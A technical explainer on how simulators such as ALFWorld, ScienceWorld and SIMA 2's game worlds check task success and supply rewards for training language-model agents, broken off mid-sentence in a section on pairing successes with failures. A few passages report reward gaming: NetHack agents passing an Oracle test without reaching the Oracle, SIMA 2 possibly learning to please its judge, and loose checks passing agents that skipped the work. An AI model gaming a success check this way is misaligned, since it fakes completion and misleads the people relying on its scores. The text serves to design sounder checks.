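# Success signals from household, text-game and open-world simulators for training language-model agents

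## How a simulated world gives an agent feedback

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of a situation, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times and each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. A simulator is a program that keeps a record of a small artificial world and updates it after every command, so it can compute the reward from that record without a person watching. Researchers have built such worlds from text adventures, household scenes, school science experiments and commercial video games. A common choice for language models is ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) call it the main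 benchmark for this kind of training.

One ALFWorld task reads "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". Chen and Chen trace a scripted agent that solves it in ten steps. The agent looks in cabinets 6 and 5, finds a bowl in cabinet 4, takes it, washes it and puts it away. ALFWorld words each kind of goal in two ways, and *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) prints two full attempts at the other wording, "put a clean bowl in cabinet", in the same kitchen. The opening text lists six cabinets, three countertops, a fridge, a sink basin and other furniture, but not their contents. In the better attempt, the agent sends `go to cabinet 1` and gets back "On the cabinet 1, you see a bowl 1." It sends `take bowl 1 from cabinet 1`, goes to the sink, sends `clean bowl 1 with sinkbasin 1`, returns to the cabinet and sends `put bowl 1 in/on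 cabinet 1`. After these six commands, it receives a reward of 1.

The other attempt goes wrong just after the agent picks up the bowl. The agent repeats the same `take` command while already holding the bowl, and the simulator prints "Nothing happens." The agent then searches drawers and countertops for a "bowl 3" that has not appeared in any observation, and tries more than once to take a potato instead. It never visits the sink, and it receives a reward of 0.

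*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) specifies the reply "Nothing happens." for every command that fails or changes nothing. An agent gets this reply when it tries to open the fridge from across the room, or to put a watch into a safe it has just closed. The reply gives no reason, so the agent has to work out whether it misspelled a name, stood in the wrong place or forgot to open a door.

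### States, observations and returns

Each attempt is an episode. It runs from the reset of the simulator to success, failure or a step limit, which Shridhar and colleagues set at 50 commands. For the parts of an episode, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, use the tuple

$$(\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}).$$

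$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of instructions, and the sentence about the bowl is one instruction $u$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state $s_t$ is everything the simulator stores about the world after $t$ commands. ALFWorld stores it as a list of logical facts, such as the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, the texts the agent reads. The transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ gives the next state. For example, opening the microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open". The reward function $\mathcal{R}: \mathcal{U} \times \mathcal{S} \to \mathbb{R}$ compares a state with the instruction and returns a number.

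A language model's action usually includes some reasoning as well as a command. In a transcript from *SEED* (2026), an agent with the task "clean some ladle and put it in drawer" writes that ladles are often on dining tables or in cabinets, then sends the command `go to diningtable 1`, which is the only part the simulator acts on.

The agent never reads $s_t$. It reads an observation $o_t$, which covers the spot where it stands, and a bowl behind a closed cabinet door is in the state but in no observation until the agent opens the door. This is partial observability, and the full name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent therefore has to act on its history,

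$$h_t = (u, o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $o_0$ is the opening text. Xi and colleagues write $s_t$ for the history too, a common habit in this literature that hides the difference between the simulator's record and the agent's view of it. The policy $\pi_\theta$, a language model with weights $\theta$, draws the next action from a probability distribution, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$. In practice it may get less than the whole history. The trained agents that Chen and Chen examined see only the last two steps, so anything they saw earlier has to be found again or guessed.

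A complete episode of $T$ actions is a trajectory $\tau$, and its return is the sum of its rewards,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after action $a_t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the end, a ten-step success returns about 0.91 and a fifty-step success about 0.61. With $\gamma = 1$ both return 1. Training looks for weights that maximise the expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[G(\tau)]$, and in the undiscounted case, with a reward of 1 or 0, this is simply the probability that the agent succeeds.

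### Sparse and dense reward

ALFWorld gives a sparse, terminal reward, a number that arrives only when the episode ends. The attempt that found the bowl and then lost track of it gets the same 0 as one that sends `look` fifty times, and the reward for the successful attempt doesn't show that the trip to the sink was more useful than any other step. Most text games written for people give rewards a little more often. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual rate at one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps for a player on the best path.

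A dense reward gives an agent credit for progress before it finishes the task. ScienceWorld (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a text simulator of school science experiments, gives each task between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove or warming a substance by 10°C. The agent's score rises towards 1 as it meets them.

With sparse reward, every episode returns 0 until the agent first succeeds, so until then there is nothing to reinforce. Shridhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tried reinforcement learning on ALFWorld. Their network wrote its commands one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they put the chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random at $7.02 \times 10^{-44}$. They switched to imitating a scripted expert. Pretrained language models start with a much higher chance of success. In tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct,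 an open model with three billion parameters, completed 13.2% of ALFWorld tasks before any training on them, and the seven-billion-parameter version completed 26.6%. These rates are low, but they are high enough for some episodes to earn a reward of 1.

### Why take the reward from the simulator

The same loop could use other rewards. A person could rate each transcript, or researchers could collect human ratings, train a second network to predict them and let that network score new transcripts. The second network is called a learned reward model, and it is the usual basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chat assistants follow instructions. There may be no better reward for a chat reply, since no program records whether the reply helped. But a simulator does record where the bowl is and whether it is clean, so the success check, the code that decides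 whether the agent completed the task, only has to compare a few facts with the goal.

The comparison takes very little time. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent on the text version of ALFWorld at 6.1 episodes per second, with the simulator running on ordinary processors. At that rate, 50,000 episodes take a little over two hours. A rater who needed one minute per episode would need more than 800 hours.

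The simulator's feedback is also repeatable. Games from the TextWorld engine have no randomness in their transitions, so the same commands from the same start lead to the same final state and reward. Human raters can disagree, and learned scores can be inconsistent. MUSE, the agent in the successful bowl attempt, chose its commands with a network that estimated the chance of success of several imagined continuations. The network gave 0.61 to one continuation and 0.50 to another with identical printed text, though both break off mid-sentence and may have differed later. The network was forecasting the outcome of an unfinished episode, which is harder than checking a finished one, but a learned judge of finished episodes can make similar errors.

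Another advantage is that the check does not depend on the agent's method. An agent in ScienceWorld can melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the counter, and the simulator registers the melted ice in each case. Written answers are harder to grade: Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which comparison with a single reference explanation underestimated the quality of science explanations by up to 40%. A drawback of checking only the final state is that it does not show whether the agent reached that state as the designer intended.

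### How TextWorld and ALFRED became ALFWorld

ALFWorld took its logic-based state tracking from two projects. One is TextWorld, which Côté and colleagues built largely at Microsoft Research to generate text adventures automatically. It represents a game's state as a set of facts, and the player wins when all the facts in a specified set hold, for instance that the apple is in the player's inventory. Earlier research had mostly used commercial games such as Zork, whose internal state was much harder to access.

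The other project, *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), came from computer vision and robotics. It collected 25,743 written instructions for 8,055 demonstrations of household chores in 120 rooms of AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator. The agent sees camera images and makes small movements, around 50 per demonstration. Each demonstration began with a goal, such as a heated potato resting on a table top, written in a formal planning language. A planning program with full knowledge of the room then produced the demonstration. The first baseline agent, which saw only the camera view, succeeded less than 5% of the time.

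TextWorld and ALFRED both describe their worlds in logic, so one description can define a scene in both. ALFWorld describes each ALFRED scene in a planning language and generates a text game with the same objects and furniture. A text command such as `clean bowl 1 with sinkbasin 1` stands for a series of movements in the 3D version. ALFWorld was designed for agents to train in text and then act in the 3D rooms, but much of the later work on language models uses only the text version.

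ScienceWorld followed in 2022 with 30 tasks in ten connected locations and simplified simulations of heat, electric circuits and plant growth. BabyAI, from 2018, is a grid world with short instructions such as "go to the yellow ball". NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game with maps drawn in keyboard characters, has much longer episodes and a new dungeon each time. Among the Minecraft-style environments, TextCraft reduces the game to collecting and combining ingredients by text command, and Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game included in the *BALROG* test suite (2024).

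### Six task types and three sets of tasks

ALFWorld keeps six of ALFRED's seven task types and leaves out chores that involve slicing food or carrying things in a portable container. Shridhar and colleagues divided the tasks as follows.

| Task type | Example | Training | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
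| Clean & Place | clean the knife and put in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | heat a mug and put on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

ALFWorld's seen split reuses combinations of task type, object, destination and room from training, but changes where the objects are and how many there are. The unseen split always uses rooms that were absent from training, with different furniture and layouts, although a pairing such as bowl and cabinet may have appeared in training. Neither split contains a new type of task or a new command. The unseen games probably come from a small number of rooms, since ALFRED's unseen validation set covers only four.

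Both splits are small, so one game changes the overall score by about 0.7 percentage points and the score on the unseen Pick Two tasks by almost six. Some studies also report ALFWorld results on other splits. Xi and colleagues train on 2,420 tasks and test on 200, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with results on the 140-game and 134-game splits.

### The admissible-action list

At every step, many training set-ups also give the agent a list of the commands currently available, so it can choose a command instead of composing one. Côté and colleagues define an admissible command as one that the game is guaranteed to parse and that either changes the state or returns information about it. The TextWorld engine finds these commands by checking which of its rules apply to the current facts.

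An example action list in *STAPO* (2026) has 32 entries. The task is "put a cool bowl in cabinet", and the agent stands at the open cabinet 10. Of the entries, 28 are places to go, and the rest are `close cabinet 10`, `examine cabinet 10`, `inventory` and `look`. No entry begins with `take`, so the cabinet holds nothing to pick up. In an episode from *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the entry `take mug 1 from cabinet 1` appears once the agent reaches that cabinet. The list repeats part of the observation in a form that is easier to use.

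The simulator's list of valid commands also gives the agent the exact object names it must use. When Chen and Chen removed the list from the prompts of agents trained with it, every agent failed every game. One wrote `go to coffee table 1` where the simulator accepts only `coffeetable 1`. Shridhar and colleagues found a related problem in 2020. Agents that chose from the engine's candidate commands quickly overfitted, and none succeeded in the 3D rooms, where no engine provides such a list.

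A prompt can instead give a fixed set of command patterns. The prompt without a list in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives eleven, such as `take (object) from (receptacle)`, and the model has to fill in names from what it has read. Models can learn to do this. Xi and colleagues gave no list in ALFWorld, and after training there their two models completed about 92% of the test tasks. The best agent that Chen and Chen tested completed nearly the same share, 91.8% of the unseen games, although it was trained with the list and could copy commands instead of composing them.

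## Choosing an environment and its success check

An agent trained on a simulator's reward learns to do whatever the success check accepts, so choosing an environment also means choosing a check. The maintainers of OpenEnv, a common interface between environments and training programs, define the boundaries of a task before they choose a reward (*Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv*, Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). These boundaries are which actions are valid, what the agent can see and what counts as completion. A check can produce a false success, by passing an episode in which the agent did not do the task, or a false failure, by rejecting one in which it did.

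False successes do the most damage while the agent is weak. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the policy really completes the task, $\alpha$ the share of failed episodes that the check passes, and $\beta$ the share of completed episodes that it rejects. The share of rewarded episodes that deserve their reward is

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

Suppose the check marks 2% of failed episodes as successes ($\alpha$ = 2%) and never marks a success as a failure ($\beta$ = 0). If a policy succeeds in half its episodes, 98% of the rewards go to real successes, but that share falls to 61% if it succeeds in only 3% of them. The remaining rewards reinforce behavior that didn't complete the task. False failures mostly slow learning down, but if they all fall on one way of doing the task, the agent learns to avoid it.

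### A logical test on the final state

ALFWorld's goals use the same vocabulary as its list of facts about the room. In outline, the goal "put a clean bowl in cabinet" is

$$\exists\, o, r:\ \text{bowl}(o) \wedge \text{clean}(o) \wedge \text{cabinet}(r) \wedge \text{in}(o, r),$$

which is true when some clean bowl is in some cabinet. Any bowl and any cabinet will do, because the instruction templates of Shridhar and colleagues name classes of object, not individual ones. For "put two pencils in drawer", the formula also has to require two different objects, or a single pencil would count twice.

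*BEHAVIOR* (2021) applies the same idea to household activities in a 3D physics simulator. Each activity is a pair of logical conditions, one for the start and one for the goal. ALFWorld's planning language also has to define what each action does, but BEHAVIOR's language describes only states and leaves the effects of actions to the physics. One task that appears in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a test of language models on such activities, tells the agent to check every sweater for lint, make sure none is dusty and put them all on the bed. Its goal is

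$$\forall x:\ \text{sweater}(x) \rightarrow \big(\neg\,\text{dusty}(x) \wedge \text{ontop}(x, \text{bed})\big).$$

The formula has no term for "check", so an agent can pass without inspecting any sweaters. The formula is also true in a room with no sweaters, so a simulator in which agents can destroy things would need a further condition.

Quantifiers such as "every" and "some" in a task's goal prevent many false failures. If a task asks for an apple in each of two jars, it doesn't matter which apple goes in which jar. *Embodied Agent Interface* finds that a BEHAVIOR task has on average 6.7 facts to make true and about 4,164 sets of facts that would satisfy it. A check that compared the room with a single reference answer would reject nearly all of these sets.

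The goal formula is easy to write. Most of the work is in the simulator, which must track every property used in a goal. In a physics simulator, someone also has to write the code that decides whether a sweater hanging half off the bed is "on top" of it. In the first version of BEHAVIOR, cooking only changed a single object from uncooked to cooked. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) added rules that turn a list of ingredients into baked goods, using a mixer and an oven. The project collected one definition for each of 1,000 activities. It had people rate definitions from 1 to 5 on questions that running the code can't answer: whether the objects were relevant, the starting positions made sense, the goals fitted the activity and the whole definition was reasonable.

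Mismatched wording can produce false failures too. When Shridhar and colleagues replaced ALFWorld's template instructions with descriptions written by people, the success rate of their agent BUTLER in unseen 3D rooms fell from 10% to 3%. The descriptions contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates lack. Much of the drop probably came from the agent failing to understand the descriptions. But a person who writes "put it on the side" may also have meant a place that the success formula doesn't accept, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

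The success check also includes limits on the episode. According to *FILM* (2021), an agent fails an ALFRED episode if it takes more than 1,000 steps or makes more than 10 failed movements, even if it completes the task. In the text version of ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues allowed 50 commands, while Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, allowed 40. The difference is larger in ScienceWorld, where the designers allowed 100 and Lei and colleagues allowed 30. The same policy could have quite different success rates under those two limits.

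One can test a final-state check by first running it on episodes from a scripted expert. ALFWorld's expert splits "heat and place" into finding the object, picking it up, finding the microwave, heating the object, finding the destination and putting the object there. The check should pass every expert episode. If it rejects one in the 3D version, that episode needs a closer look, because the expert's plan sometimes fails due to the physics. The check should also reject episodes that leave out a necessary command, use an egg when the task calls for a potato, or stop right after the reset.

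### Partial credit for goal conditions

ALFRED's second measure, goal-condition success, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. It is the share of required conditions that hold at the end of the episode. Shridhar and colleagues divide "put a hot potato on the countertop" into three conditions: the agent has heated some object, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. A cold potato on the counter scores 1/3. Their example in the original ALFRED benchmark also requires slicing, and a cold slice on the counter scores 2/4.

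These scores take little extra work to compute because they reuse parts of the goal formula, but what earns credit depends on how the designer divides the goal. Taken literally, the three potato conditions give 2/3 to an agent that heats an egg and puts a cold potato on the counter, even though it heated the wrong object. Full task success still requires every condition, so partial scoring adds no false reports of full success.

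Averages of partial scores are harder to interpret than success rates. A mean of 1/3 could come from an agent that completes a third of the tasks and scores zero on the rest, or from one that completes none but meets a third of the goal conditions each time, such as by putting a potato on the counter without heating it. BUTLER completed none of the unseen "examine in light" tasks in 3D but met 15% of their goal conditions.

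Researchers still use the measure. *PokeGym* (2026), mainly a test of agents in a 3D game, reports it on 174 ALFRED tasks. It also reports a version that multiplies the score by the ratio of a reference path's length to the agent's own, so an agent that meets every condition in twice as many steps as the reference scores 50%. This standard is demanding because the planner that produced ALFRED's reference paths did not have to search.

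A simple test is to cut an expert episode short after each command and compute the score each time. The score should reach 1 only at the end, and any earlier rise should match a step that a person would call progress.

### Scored subgoals in ScienceWorld

Each ScienceWorld task has optional subgoals and a few required goals, and both kinds add to the score as the agent meets them. Wang and colleagues wrote the required goals so that they do not depend on the method. For melting, the agent must send `focus on` with the name of the substance and then turn that substance from solid to liquid. The `focus` command has no physical effect, but it makes the agent declare which object it means to work on, so that ice melting unnoticed in another room doesn't count. This requirement also introduces a false failure, since an agent that melts the right ice without declaring it has not met the required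 goals.

One task asks whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The agent has to focus on the fork, then put it in a blue box if it conducts and a green box if it doesn't. In the transcript that Wang and colleagues print, the agent finds the fork in the kitchen, focuses on it and carries it to the workshop. It connects a battery to an orange wire and the fork to a red light bulb, completes the circuit, and examines the bulb, which is on. The score passes through 0.5 and 0.7 before reaching 1.0 when the agent moves the fork to the blue box.

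An agent that guesses between the two boxes is right half the time. It may also already know that metal conducts, and Wang and colleagues point out that it could then solve the task in fewer steps by skipping the experiment. They therefore built a paired task in which the object has a name such as "unknown substance B" and randomly generated properties. This prevents the agent from relying on prior knowledge, but guessing still works half the time.

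The optional subgoals follow the usual way of doing each experiment, so an agent that boils water over a campfire may miss credit it would have earned by using the stove. In some variations the stove is broken, so a subgoal for turning it on would need a substitute. The discussion of intermediate rewards covers how such subgoals change what an agent learns.

A random agent is a useful source of bad episodes here. One that picked valid commands at random scored 0.03 or less on most ScienceWorld tasks, but it scored 0.63 on "find a non-living thing", where the trained agent with the best overall results scored 0.56. Most things in a house are not alive, so a randomly chosen object often earns much of the credit. Trained agents struggled with the remaining step, putting the object in the right container. A score of 0.6 on this task is therefore not evidence of skill. Lei and colleagues avoid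 the problem by giving a reward of 1 for a perfect score and 0 for anything less, which makes ScienceWorld's reward as sparse as ALFWorld's.

This kind of check takes a lot of work to build. The simulator has about 40,000 lines of code, and its designers wrote 30 scripted experts to supply correct solutions for all 7,200 task variations. Those solutions use only standard methods, so anyone testing the check should add a few handwritten ones that use the campfire or the countertop.

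### Items and positions

In many games, the success check needs only a single comparison. In a crafting game such as TextCraft, the check is whether the target item is in the agent's inventory. For "go to the yellow ball", BabyAI compares the agent's position and direction with the ball's location, and a NetHack task can test whether the agent is standing on a staircase. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) uses similar checks for an agent that plays 3D games from video with a keyboard and mouse. In its research worlds, success at "lift the cube" depends on an object's position, and success at "gather wood" depends on whether the agent gets a resource.

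A success check takes only a few lines of code if the program exposes the relevant variable, but it can give false successes when that variable leaves out part of the task. An inventory test passes an agent that picked up a finished pickaxe when the task was to make one, and a position test can pass an agent that only wandered past the ball. In NetHack, agents have exploited a test for reaching a character called the Oracle, passing it without reaching the character. Running the check right after the environment resets catches items that the agent already holds, and running it on a random agent shows how often wandering is enough to pass.

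Recordings of people playing are good test episodes for these games. The SIMA Team had players with general gaming experience try 16 tasks sampled from MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks, and they succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts. The rate was low mainly because an unfamiliar game is difficult. But experienced players also failed tasks in games they knew, often because time ran out. Some limits were as short as three seconds, so a moment of inattention or a slow connection could cause a failure. For the agent's reinforcement learning, the team kept only tasks that a person could finish within the limit.

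### Matching a target observation

All of these checks need someone to write down a goal. State2State, the method of Lei and colleagues, takes its goals from the environment. A program explores by choosing random valid commands and records the text that the simulator prints. Lei and colleagues discard error messages, select a varied set of the remaining observations and replay the original commands three times from the same start, keeping an observation only if it appears each time. It then becomes the target $o^*$ of a new task. At each step the reward is

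$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{match}(o_t, o^*), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where "match" means that the two texts are identical after minor clean-up. The same rule serves every task, so the cost is mostly simulator time. The method produced 4,256 tasks from ALFWorld and 8,000 from ScienceWorld.

One ALFWorld target is "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1." Random exploration also reaches states that no teacher would assign, such as a ScienceWorld inventory in which a green light bulb is wired to a door and a drain. Some targets are easy, such as the 733 in ALFWorld that are messages about arriving somewhere, compared with 204 about heating.

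Exact matching is strict. If the target text lists nine items in a fridge and the agent has already taken out the apple, the text differs and the reward is 0, even if the agent has done everything else. By contrast, the heating message is the same whatever has happened in the rest of the kitchen, so matching it confirms one event and little about the wider state. The three replays test only whether a target is reachable. Finding out whether reaching it teaches anything useful takes a training run.

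Lei and colleagues did several, using the method as a preliminary stage. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, went from 33.5% to 44.9% on ordinary ALFWorld tasks after State2State alone, but fell from 23.6% to 21.0% on ScienceWorld. The larger Qwen3-8B gained about two points on each. The benefits were clearer after further training on the ordinary tasks:

| Model and test | Ordinary training only | State2State first |
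|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 92.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 52.1% | 56.0% |

The models in the right-hand column had up to 80 extra training steps, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Lei and colleagues made ordinary training long enough for the models without the extra stage to converge. In a more direct control, they first trained Qwen3-4B in ScienceWorld on either State2State targets or ordinary tasks for the same number of steps, then trained both versions on ALFWorld. The State2State version finished at 89.4% and the other at 86.9%, a difference of about seven games out of 274, which slightly favours the target observations. The source of the targets also seems to matter. On ScienceWorld, targets from random exploration led to a better final result than targets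 from a stronger language model's exploration (55.5% against 52.6%), perhaps because the language model kept to the kinds of states that ordinary tasks involve.

### Reading success from the screen

Commercial 3D games generally expose neither their internal state nor a text description of it. To detect success in these games, the SIMA Team wrote programs that read on-screen text, such as a pop-up message or a menu title, and sometimes check pixel colours or the agent's key presses. A person must write a rule for each task but can then run it on any number of episodes. These rules miss any success that leaves no trace the programs can read.

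Checks for on-screen text can also pass an agent that opens the right menu by accident. The newer version of the tests therefore requires the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, on the assumption that an agent that has finished on purpose will pause. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after completion. SIMA 1, the previous agent, had lower success rates on the revised tests, which have both harder tasks and stricter rules. The time requirement also wrongly fails an agent that opens the correct menu and promptly closes it.

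Where no rule would work, five people independently watched and rated each video, because raters sometimes disagree. Their ratings can also be used to label the known good and bad episodes for an automatic judge.

*SIMA 2* also describes such a judge, a Gemini model that watches the video of an episode and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covers completion and directness, so unnecessary actions lower the score. The team adjusted the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of episode pairs. Another Gemini model proposed tasks, and SIMA 2 trained on its own scored attempts, without human demonstrations from the new game.

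The test game was ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from SIMA 2's earlier training. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first passed the threshold on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it passed on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. The same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the agent may have partly learned to do what the judge scores highly. A separate test gives better evidence. In it, people gave the agent step-by-step instructions for working through the game's sequence of buildings and tools. After training on its own attempts, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, which does not depend on the judge's score.

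### How reliable is a vision-language judge?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured some of the errors directly in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*. They used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to decide whether a simulated robot arm had completed its task. On images of a faucet-closing task, the model was right 42% of the time, which rose to 100% when it was also given a picture of the finished state for comparison.

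The arm's position also made a large difference. When the arm was near its position in expert videos, the model classified every success and failure correctly. When the arm was far from that position, the model recognised only 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It answered "failed" for 80% of the images in both groups, so its answer carried no information about the outcome. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 50% would have hidden this pattern, so the two error rates are worth reporting separately.

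VLMeg is meant to show the judge only images that it can assess. It adapts a video generator with three to five expert videos, then generates a video of a successful episode from the current starting position. During the real episode, a small network compares each camera image with the final part of the generated video. If no image is similar enough, the episode gets no success reward and the judge is never called. Otherwise, the judge sees the most similar image, along with the starting image and the generated end state. This worked better than always showing the judge the last image, in which the arm may block the view.

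The filter adds a bias against unusual solutions. An agent that closes the faucet in an unexpected way may never resemble the generated video, and the filter then records a false failure without the judge checking the faucet. The similarity measure can't replace the judge either. When Liu and colleagues trained on similarity alone, arm movements that looked right but did not complete the task could receive high rewards.

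Judges also add time and new points of failure. A run of 300,000 steps took 6.6 hours with VLMeg, including 3.1 hours to generate videos, compared with 5.2 and 5.5 hours with two learned reward models. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project on painting with code in which timeouts and unavailable scorers produced a score of 0, as if the model had painted badly. The developer, Sergio Paniego, changed the program to return no score in these cases and excluded those attempts from training.

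A judge needs more test episodes than a logical formula does, because its errors are irregular. Even if it correctly rejects 100 known failures, it could still accept up to about 3% of failures, at 95% confidence. If the agent rarely succeeds, that error rate is enough to make a large share of the rewards false. The test failures should include near misses, such as a faucet that is almost closed, as well as episodes in which the agent does nothing.

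### Comparing the options

The starting model's success rate often decides whether an environment is usable. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and get no training signal if all of them fail or all succeed. With eight attempts and a 3.2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 23%. With a 24% success rate, that chance rises to about 89%. These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, successes cluster on the easy tasks, so a larger share of tasks provide no signal.

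A low starting success rate may reflect the command format more than the task. ALFWorld rejects a slightly wrong name, but ScienceWorld accepts several wordings and prompts the agent to choose when a name is ambiguous, such as when a room has two apples. The Agentic AI Foundation reports a similar effect in calendar tasks. Agents completed about 90% of the tasks when given exact calendar identifiers and about 40% when the same tasks were written in ordinary language. Simplified settings can also raise the starting rate. ScienceWorld has five, including instant travel between rooms, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which were on.

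The starting rates below for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld come from Lei and colleagues, whose prompts listed the available commands. The starting rates for the game worlds come from *SIMA 2* and are for Gemini models before any training on gameplay.

| Environment and check | Speed | Reward density | Action format | Starting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, final-state test | About 6 episodes per second | One reward at the end | Exact object names | Qwen3-4B 34%, Qwen3-8B 75% |
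| ScienceWorld, scored subgoals | Text only, but often long experiments | Rises with each subgoal, or 1 for a perfect score only | 25 commands with flexible wording, about 200,000 combinations with objects | Qwen3-4B 24%, Qwen3-8B 32% |
| Either of these, target observation | Text speed, after a round of random exploration | One reward for an exact match | Same as the original environment | Depends on the target |
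| ALFRED in 3D, goal conditions | Training about 7 times slower than in text | Partial credit at the end | Small movements chosen from camera images, at most 10 failures | Under 5% for the first baseline |
| SIMA 2's training worlds, game state or screen text | Video at the pace of the game | Mostly at the end, with some extra rewards | Keyboard and mouse commands in a fixed text format | Gemini Flash-Lite 3.2%, Gemini Pro 7.0% |
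| Simulated robot arm, vision-language judge | 6.6 hours for 300,000 steps | One verdict per episode, plus a similarity reward at each step | Direct control of the arm | Policy starts untrained |

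## Training on success at the end of an episode

An ALFWorld episode can contain several hundred tokens of reasoning and commands, and a terminal reward gives one number for all of them. The simplest training method trains the model to imitate successful episodes and discards the rest. Other methods also use the failures, either by pairing a failed attempt with a successful one or by calculating how much better or worse each attempt did than expected.

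### Imitating successful episodes

In filtered imitation, the policy attempts a set of tasks, and the success check picks out the episodes that completed them. Supervised training then raises the probability of the actions in those episodes. If $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of successful episodes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}^+}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

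The agent's reasoning and commands count towards the loss, while the simulator's replies serve only as context. The method needs a success check and some successful episodes, but no critic. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this method as a standard way to train language-model agents.

Filtered imitation is close to reinforcement learning. The basic policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the expected return, is

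$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, failed episodes contribute nothing to this expression, and the remaining terms give an update in the same direction as filtered imitation on fresh episodes. In practice, though, filtered imitation usually makes several passes over stored episodes, some of them from earlier versions of the policy.

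Micheli and Fleuret (2021) ran an early test on ALFWorld in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*. They trained a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 42 of the 3,553 expert demonstrations, then let it attempt tasks and trained it further on its successes. Its success rate on the unseen split rose from 40% to 60%. The same model trained on all the demonstrations reached 95%, so training on its own successes only partly made up for the missing demonstrations. *Re-ReST* (2024) gave a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model no successful examples, only a report of success or failure and a second model to reflect on stalled attempts. The Llama-2 model's success rate on the unseen games rose from 8.9% to 37.3%.

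The amount of training data depends on how often the policy already succeeds. In a robot-control recipe from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), the policy attempts each simulated task 30 times and trains on the episodes the simulator marks as successful. This gives about 15 examples per task if the policy succeeds half the time, but only about one if it succeeds 3% of the time.

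Filtered imitation also copies the wasted steps in a successful episode. If an agent opens five empty drawers before it finds the mug, training makes it more likely to open all five again. *Pangu-Agent* (2023) limits this problem by keeping only the successes with the highest discounted returns, which favours short episodes when the reward comes at the end.

Failed episodes also contain useful steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual check of 20 episodes from software tasks, in which at most 24% of the steps in failed episodes were mistakes. Filtered imitation discards the good steps in failed episodes along with the bad ones, and it never trains the policy directly against the mistakes.

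### Learning from pairs of successes and failures

Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trial and Error*, trains on failures by contrasting them with successes. It begins with a warm-up on expert episodes. The agent then attempts each training task once, and ETO pairs its attempt with the expert's episode for the same task. The episode with the higher reward is $\tau^w$ and the other is $\tau^l$. If both succeeded, ETO discards the pair. The loss is

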